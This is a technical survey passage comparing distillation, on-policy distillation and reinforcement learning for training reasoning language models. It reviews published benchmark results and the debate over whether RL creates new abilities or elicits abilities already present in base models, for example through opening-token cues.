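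Later work on smaller models also suggests that distillation works better than reinforcement learning. *FIPO* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek started from to make its distilled 7B model. Ordinary GRPO reached 22.0% on AIME 2024, DAPO reached 36.0% and a new algorithm reached 40.0%, all well below the 55.5% that DeepSeek reports for distillation.

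*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that training a base model on even a small number of R1's solutions can produce better results than applying reinforcement learning to the same model. The distilled models wrote much like R1, using human-sounding words and logical connectors that were rare in the output of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the distilled models reason more flexibly, but their similarity in style to R1 doesn't prove that flexibility explains their higher scores.

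### Mistral's result

Mistral ran its comparison while making Magistral Small. It started with Mistral Small 3 Instruct, which has 24 billion parameters, and used Magistral Medium as the teacher. Many of the example solutions came from the teacher's own training run. Mistral kept the correct ones, left out short ones from early in the run, and gave extra weight to problems that the teacher had often failed. It then added the teacher's responses to many other kinds of prompts, because variety was important for distillation. Ordinary instruction data made up a tenth of the set, to preserve the model's other abilities.

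After four passes through this data, Mistral applied reinforcement learning to the distilled model. It also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone. *Magistral* compares all three:

| Test (%) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Both (Magistral Small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, maj@64 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
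| AIME 2025, maj@64 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone matched distillation on AIME 2024. It led by 5.4 points on GPQA, while distillation led by 5.8 points on the older LiveCodeBench set. Distillation also led by 3.7 points on AIME 2025, which is probably the fairer mathematics test because Mistral used AIME 2024 scores to choose which version of the distilled model to keep.

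Adding reinforcement learning to the distilled model improved all of its single-sample scores. Mistral describes the gain as more than 5 points across various benchmarks, but only the two AIME scores rose that much. The others rose by 1.1 to 4.8 points.

Reinforcement learning did not improve the model's voting scores. On AIME 2024, the score from a vote among 64 samples fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, or from 27 correct answers to 25. A difference of two questions is too small to show that training made voting worse, but the voting score on AIME 2025 did not rise either. The training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

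### Why the two companies disagree

On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 25.6 points higher than its model trained by reinforcement learning alone, while Mistral's distilled model scored 0.4 points lower than its counterpart. Most of the difference between these two results comes from the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Mistral's scored 18.8 points higher than DeepSeek's, while Mistral's distilled model scored 7.2 points lower than DeepSeek's.

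DeepSeek's teacher model, R1, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and Mistral's, Magistral Medium, scored 73.6%. The weaker teacher could explain some of the 7.2-point gap between the students, but Mistral's student was also smaller.

DeepSeek started from a base model that scored near 0% on AIME 2024, according to *DAPO*, while Mistral started from a model that could already follow instructions. In Mistral's test of training on mathematics or code alone, a 24-billion-weight model scored 32.2% before training. If the run in the table began from the same version, reinforcement learning added about 34 points, compared with about 47 in DeepSeek's run. Mistral's higher score may then come more from a better starting model than from better training, although the base model probably failed some problems because it didn't follow the required format.

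Better algorithms probably explain only part of the gap. DAPO brought the base model DeepSeek used to 50%, 3 points above DeepSeek's own run but far below Mistral's 65.8%.

Mistral chose its mathematics problems with the help of another 24-billion-parameter model, so their difficulty may have been especially suitable for training a model of that size. The two companies' distillation sets also came from different teacher models and covered different mixtures of subjects.

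Each company used the same starting model for both methods, so the comparison within each paper is fair in that respect. But neither company repeated it with another teacher, starting model, training set or algorithm while holding the rest constant. We therefore can't tell from the published results how much each factor contributed.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek left open how much reinforcement learning would improve its distilled models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, tested this at Nvidia on the 7B and 14B models, at first using only mathematics problems:

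| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| + reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| + reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 67.4 | 58.9 |

The 14B model came within about a point of R1 on AIME 2024 and scored higher than DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. Training on mathematics also improved its programming, as it had in Mistral's experiments. By contrast, a 14B model that other developers had fine-tuned only on mathematics solutions scored 76.3% on AIME 2024 but just 19.3% on LiveCodeBench.

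Chen and colleagues still used the teacher, R1, to choose the problems. They kept those where R1's most common answer in up to eight attempts was correct, then removed any that R1 could solve in under 2,000 tokens, which left about 49,000. Later in training, they kept only the problems that the student solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts.

Raising the response limit in stages from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 worked better than starting at 16,000 or 24,000. Training used only one update per batch, because entropy collapsed within about 100 steps with two or four.

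A second phase trained the models on code. Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics and code separately because checking 1,024 responses took about 4 seconds for mathematics and 552 for code. The training required 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors, so the method is practical for a company but not for most individual developers.

Mistral fine-tuned a larger model on 1.3 million of R1's solutions and then trained it with reinforcement learning, which added more than 12 points on AIME 2025. This result supports the same conclusion.

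### Distillation on the student's own responses

Ordinary distillation has a weakness when responses are long. The student learns from text the teacher wrote, but later has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. If the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a mistake at each token, it has less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000 tokens without one.

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses in *DeepSeek-V4* to combine several specialists, avoids this because the teacher scores the student's own responses. It also works with a single teacher and a small student. In the simplest version, the advantage of token t in response o to question q is

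$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares the methods to different ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the beginner's own moves.

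In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalize the words that begin the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong answer, because the answer follows predictably from what came before.

This kind of training doesn't need a verifier or even complete responses, and the teacher only has to process the student's text, which is cheaper than writing its own. Alibaba used it for the smaller models in its Qwen3 series, after a first phase of ordinary distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model:

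| Training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | – | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| + reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| + on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation, presumably not counting what was used to train the teacher. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases of distillation for Alibaba's small image-and-text models.

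Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own setup. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Assuming the earlier trend had continued, the lab estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the original base model. The student matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning therefore seems to go into finding a good way to solve the problems, which another model can then learn quickly.

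### When a better teacher doesn't help

On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher scores higher than the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student. It improved only a little when the teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but much more when the teacher was a version of that 7B model with further reinforcement learning.

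They also took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it on feedback from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored slightly higher. The model fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. The same thing happened when the feedback came from its own earlier version.

The two R1-Distill models had learned from the same solutions, so they seem to assign high probability to nearly the same tokens despite their different sizes. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something the student has not, and its reasoning must be similar enough to the student's for the student to learn from it. When their reasoning styles differ too much, a first round of ordinary distillation helps. They also found that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable later in a response, which could limit the method for very long reasoning.

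### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

A developer can also use distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning, but the model with the best score beforehand may not finish best. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over eight text benchmarks:

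| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary distillation | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

Ordinary distillation gave the best starting score but the worst final one. It had reduced the model's entropy at words linked to reasoning to 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the unprepared model and 1.05 after on-policy distillation. Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation brings the student closer to the teacher while leaving it enough alternatives to explore.

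Mistral, by contrast, got better results from reinforcement learning when it did ordinary distillation first. It also noticed much lower entropy in its distilled model and raised the upper clip limit to 0.3 to encourage exploration, which may have helped. In Dong and colleagues' tests on images and text, the three final scores were within two points of each other, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

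### Which method to choose

Ordinary distillation is the best choice for a developer who has a strong teacher model's solutions and a limited budget, especially if the base model has around 7 billion weights or fewer. Reinforcement learning alone has done much worse on models of that size.

If the developer can also run the teacher and get its probability for each token, on-policy distillation is a good next step. It isn't an option if the teacher is a commercial service that returns only text, or if the teacher learned from the same data as the student and offers nothing new.

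Reinforcement learning after distillation makes sense when the developer has a reliable verifier, plenty of processors and problems that the student solves only sometimes. It is most useful when users will ask for one answer at a time. If they will take a vote among dozens of answers, Mistral's results suggest that the extra training may not help. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should consider on-policy distillation as preparation, and compare the options by the student's scores after reinforcement learning.

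Without a suitable teacher, reinforcement learning is the only one of these methods available. Mistral's results suggest that it should start from an instruction-tuned model that already solves a fair share of the problems.

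## Does training add ability or bring out what the base model has?

When Mistral applied reinforcement learning to a small distilled model, the model's single answers became more accurate, but answers chosen by a vote among 64 did not. Some researchers take such results to mean that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities the base model already had. Others think it can create new ones.

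The argument that training brings out existing ability starts with the verifier, which can only reward responses the model has written. Every solution that training reinforces is therefore one the model could already produce. On this view, the base model sets the limit, and training helps the model reach it in one attempt instead of hundreds.

The opposing argument is that new ability can build up over a whole training run. Each update changes what the model writes next, and so which solutions it can find and get rewarded for. After thousands of updates, it may reliably solve problems that the base model would almost never solve. Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in Go and video games this way. An ability that nobody could ever observe is of no use, even if the base model could in principle have written any of these solutions. A language model gives every possible token some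 probability, so in principle it could also have written any book.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose the base model solves each of two test problems, A and B, 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

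If a model solves problem i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>k</sup>, so over N problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The trained model is more than four times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a user who wants a single answer, though someone who has a reliable verifier and can easily generate many samples might prefer the base model.

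The trained model falls behind only because of problem B. If it still solved B 10% of the time, it would do at least as well as the base model for any number of attempts. So when a base model overtakes its trained version, training must have made some problems harder for the model. That doesn't rule out that training can also let the model solve problems the base model couldn't.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

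Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Models trained with DAPO and Dr. GRPO were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

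One objection is that a model can guess the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, it had solved seven such problems. One had a solution that skipped too many steps to judge, and five of the other six had a sound solution.

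These checks cover few problems, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. The starting models in the programming experiments already had some fine-tuning, so those results concern what reinforcement learning adds to a fine-tuned model.

Yue and colleagues also looked at individual problems and found that training mostly raised accuracy on those the base model could already solve. They measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions and concluded that these solutions were within the range of what the base model would already write. But distillation could extend that range, because it trains a model on solutions from a stronger one.

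Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning runs on models of this size narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Many of the trained models had learned only from GSM8K and the MATH training set, and Yue and colleagues suggest longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction with an environment as ways to extend what a model can solve.

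### Steering the base model

If the base model already has the necessary skills, researchers should be able to make it use them without retraining. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this by adjusting base models' internal activity while the models generated text.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that groups sentences by patterns in a model's internal activity, on solutions from reasoning models. For each model it gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, a step being something like checking a result or backtracking. For each category, Venhoff and colleagues then found a vector, a set of numbers that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its internal activity. Their hybrid model writes each token as follows:

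1. The base model and the reasoning model both predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step that the reasoning model is taking.
4. A program adds the matching vector to the base model's activity, and the base model writes the token.

To judge the hybrid, they calculated how much of the gain from training it recovered:

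$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain on average across three sets of mathematics problems for four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. It recovered 11% for four of DeepSeek's distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation adds new skills.

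The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, and training fitted the vectors to that model's choices, so the 76% doesn't mean that the base model could do this alone. The figure for distilled models could instead be low because those models imitate R1's way of writing, which a few vectors may be unable to reproduce.

### Sampling from a sharper distribution

Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, needs no trained model. It raises the probability of each complete response o to a power α, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

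$$p_\alpha(o \mid q) \propto p_\theta(o \mid q)^\alpha$$

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. A has three equally likely continuations and B has only one, so the four possible responses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With α = 4, power sampling picks the response that starts with B 84% of the time. A temperature of 1/4 makes the model start with A 84% of the time, because it sharpens the probabilities of the first token without accounting for what comes later.

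A program can't list every possible response, so it approximates the distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and deciding whether to keep each change. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Karan and Du came close to GRPO's results on MATH-500 with this method. Because the method uses no rewards or new training, any improvement must come from the probabilities the base model already assigns.

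*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even randomly assigned rewards can improve reasoning in some models, according to Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to training that reinforced behaviors that were already common in the base model and happened to help. A researcher testing a new kind of reward therefore needs to compare it with a random one, at least on models where random rewards are known to work.

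### Two opening tokens

In an October 2026 study, Wang, Dravid and colleagues found a much simpler way to improve a base model. They fixed the first one or two tokens of its response and let it write the rest. They call these tokens a cue.

To find a cue, they listed the 20 most probable openings and had the model answer 30 problems 16 times with each. They chose the opening whose answers agreed most often, without checking whether the answers were right. For Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the cue was a full stop with a blank line, which counts as one token, followed by "Okay". The table compares the base model, the same model with the cue, and a version that the institute had trained by reinforcement learning:

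| Test (%) | Base | Base with cue | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |

The cue matched or beat reinforcement learning on three of the tests. On AIME 2024, the hardest test, it produced only about half of the gain that reinforcement learning did.

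The cue changes the kind of text that follows, even though it contains no advice about mathematics. In one problem, 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. The model immediately gave 1002 when the response began with "Answer", but when it began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem and got the right answer, 1251.

Longer responses explain only part of the improvement. The cue raised the average length on MATH-500 from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings led to responses twice as long as those with the cue and lowered accuracy. The cue also helped when the researchers cut off all responses at the same length, for limits of 1,000 tokens or more.

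Reinforcement learning makes the same opening more likely. A 300-step GRPO run on MATH problems raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would start with the cue from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and base models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that.

To check how much the opening of a response mattered, Wang, Dravid and colleagues had one model write the opening and the other write the rest. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

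| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | Trained | 43.7 |
| Trained | Base | 77.7 |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1 |

On these problems, nearly all of the gain came from the opening. The trained model was hardly better than the base model when it had to continue the base model's opening. In another test, the researchers edited one weight matrix in the base model's last layer to make the cue more likely. This brought accuracy close to the level reached with the cue, without any rewards for correct answers.

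The effect depends on the model. None of the tested openings worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best ones added only 2 to 3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out solutions by default.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

Wang, Dravid and colleagues suspected that "Okay" worked because of the text it had appeared with in training. Late in pretraining, Olmo-3-7B had trained on data that included reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay". To test the idea, they repeated this phase on an earlier version of the model with edited data.

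One version of the data had "chicken" in place of every "okay". After training on 10 billion tokens of it, the model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its response began with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. Given a factorization problem, the model trained on the original data invented a question about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. After training on the full 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% with the "Chicken" opening, about the same as with "Okay".

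"Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from this phase, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. They then replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in many training documents, so that "Okay" introduced questions instead. Accuracy with "Okay" as the cue fell to 0.2%, because the model wrote a new question instead of answering the one in the prompt.

They did the same with an instruction in the prompt, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". A prompt that seems to explain how to reason may therefore work partly because similar words came before worked solutions in the training data.

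These results are the strongest evidence that training brings out ability the base model already has, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. They show what makes the cue effective in two small models whose data contained reasoning traces, but they don't show that reinforcement learning always works through such cues.

### What base models have already read

A base model has had no reinforcement learning, but its training data may include a lot of reasoning generated by models that have had it. Some of the ability that reinforcement learning brings out may then come from another company's training.

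DeepSeek acknowledges this possibility for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* states that the company did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some web pages in the data contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also writes that the data's large share of mathematics and code exposed the base model to many reasoning traces. This exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the best ones.

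To reduce this problem, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it compared the result, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version:

| Test (%) | Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | DeepSeek's version after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 22.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 18.1 |

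DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself through large-scale reinforcement learning. The experiment makes it unlikely that copying o1 or its successors explains the improvement, but the base model could still have learned from people's worked solutions and from answers by earlier language models. The table also compares two ways of training the same base model and gives only single-attempt scores. Qwen2-Math-7B might have solved many of the same problems given hundreds of attempts, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

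### Building harder skills from easier ones

The best argument that reinforcement learning adds ability concerns problems with many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, point out that small improvements in each step multiply. If a problem has M steps and the model gets step j right with probability p<sub>j</sub>, independently of the others, its chance of solving the problem is

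$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{M} p_j$$

If a problem takes five steps and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24%. If training raises the chance on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 16.8%. Before training, the model had some skill at every step but almost never solved the whole problem.

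This also suggests how a model could learn, over a long training run, to solve problems that are too hard at first. In a group of 16 responses, the untrained model has only a 4% chance of solving the five-step problem at least once, so GRPO can rarely learn from it. After training on easier problems has improved the individual steps, the chance rises to 95%, and the problem becomes useful for training.

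To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues invented four kinds of symbolic puzzle that models were unlikely to have seen. One combines three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps on puzzles with a single operation, then tested them on puzzles with two to five operations.

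After training, the models solved an average of 22.6% of the test puzzles they had failed in all 128 attempts before training, where solving a puzzle meant succeeding in at least one of eight attempts. Their mean accuracy on the solved puzzles was about 60%. Accuracy on whole puzzles also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96.

Wang, Li and colleagues count this as new ability, but 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that has a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 about 73% of the time, yet it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled some models 1,024 times, and by their standard this model could already solve the problem.

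The disagreement is therefore partly about what "ability" means. Both sides can accept that training made the steps more reliable. Whether going from 0.24% to 16.8% counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. The change is large for most practical purposes, since few users would check a thousand answers to find a correct one.

The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had done well before, while the Qwen models lost much less. The objective rewards average performance, so a model can lose one skill if it gains more from others, as in the example with problems A and B. Most of the models had already gone through instruction training, so the study compares models before and after this round of reinforcement learning, not true base models.

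Other researchers make stronger claims. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, such as applying one function to the result of another, as well as to perform each skill more reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues cite this study among several in which pass@k on artificial tasks improved substantially after training. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems. The five-step calculation shows why the length of training and the order of problems could matter, since a model may need to improve on easier problems before it can earn any reward on harder ones.

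### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared several explanations on the same model and hard problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, which raised its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems of 2022 to 2025 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to match that gain by changing how the base model generated its responses. Every response had a limit of 8,192 tokens.

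| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 | – |
| Power sampling where the models probably differ | 9.84 | 24.17 | None |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23 | 35.00 | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 | 51% |
| The trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 | 90.5% |
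| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 | None |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 | 100% |

The table shows a selective version of power sampling. The ordinary version also brought no consistent gain on AIME. It scored 10.00% on the papers from 2022 to 2024, the same as standard sampling, and 13.75% on the 2025 papers, only slightly above the 13.33% for greedy decoding. It also left more responses unfinished, raising the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

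The method did better on MATH-500, where it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models. With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 408 with standard sampling. The method therefore seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

The most successful method ran the base and trained models together and replaced some of the base model's tokens. The program sampled each token from the base model unless the two models disagreed about which token was most likely. They disagreed at about 4% of positions, and there the program used the trained model's top choice.

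That is still around 250 tokens per response, and each one affects what comes after it. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. A small share of the tokens can therefore change the course of a solution.

The first token the trained model chose was always "Alright", which alone recovered 35% of the gain when the base model wrote the rest. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. Most of that came from which tokens it chose, since using the base model's top choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

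Many of the most noticeable replacements made the model stop and check. In one solution, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model's next word was "Wait", and a check for double-counting followed. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

Forcing the base model to write "Wait" did not help. One rule inserted it whenever the model started a new section right after a formula, which cut accuracy by more than half. Another inserted it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Pausing helps when there is something to check, but it can disrupt a solution that was going well. This is another reason not to treat the growing number of reflective words in R1-Zero's responses as proof of better reasoning.

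Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the changes the trained model made were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would differ most, but not which token to write there. This partly supports Venhoff and colleagues' view that training teaches a model when to use its skills. However, the choices were too varied and dependent on context for the simple rules to reproduce.

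### More problems solved than by either model

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test of Yue and colleagues, using up to 512 samples per problem:

| Method (Qwen3-4B) | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@128 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| Trained model | 19.77 | 39.41 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| Token replacement | 18.98 | 41.69 | 60.96 | 67.50 |

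The trained model's lead disappeared at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the two models combined solved more problems than the trained model alone. Choosing one model at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same single-attempt accuracy, reached only 61.45%. The trained model's choices therefore helped on problems it did not solve by itself.

A likely reason is the variety of the responses. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. Training seems to have taught the model to make good choices but also made it too repetitive to benefit fully from them. If so, a low pass@256 after training doesn't mean the model learned nothing new.

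The combination's 5.9-point lead over the base model is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the lead could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their method uses both models for every token, and that even 256 failed attempts don't show that the base model could never find a solution.

### Why the two October studies differ

Fixing the opening recovered all of the gain from training for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, but only 35% of the gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME. The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference. Olmo's base model solved 94% of MATH-500 at least once in 16 attempts, so it mainly needed to become more consistent. Qwen3-4B's base model solved only 30% of the AIME problems in 16 attempts. Fixing Olmo's opening also recovered much less of the gain on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500.

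Another test of the same base model supports the same conclusion. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.9% to 75.4%, while a cue raised it to 71.5%, which is 81% of that gain. However, they used a different prompt, a different cue and their own training run.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a cue also raised Qwen3-14B from 10.1% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, above the 26.6% its trained version scored. That version had been trained for only 300 steps on MATH problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and a cue looks more effective when compared with such modest training. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model still solved only about half of its training problems at the end of training, so it may have had more to learn from the later parts of its responses.

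The choice of cue also matters. Wang, Dravid and colleagues searched for the best opening for each model and prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues copied theirs from the trained model. Adding one more word, to make "Alright, I", reduced accuracy from 13.23% to 11.61%. A search might have found an opening that recovered more than 35%.

The studies also used different token limits, 31,744 and 8,192. A cue may start a chain of thought that is too long for the lower limit, especially on AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their test with a higher limit, so it isn't clear how much the limit affected their results.

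Finally, the two models were trained on different text. In Olmo's reasoning traces, one word had an unusually strong link to careful reasoning. A model trained on more varied text might have no single opening that works as well.

### Larger models and longer training

Both October studies used small models and short runs. The largest model in the cue study had 32 billion weights, and the largest in the intervention study had 8 billion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has 671 billion, and DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps. Both studies applied reinforcement learning directly to base models and focused on mathematics with short answers. Developers of leading models combine several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and also train on long tasks with tools.

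Some evidence already suggests that a cue can't replace such a process. Olmo-3-7B-Think, the finished reasoning model in the same family, scored 96.5% on MATH-500, almost 19 points more than the base model with its cue. Adding a cue to the finished model made no difference. But its training included fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so the gap doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues accept that multi-stage training may add abilities that their cues can't bring out.

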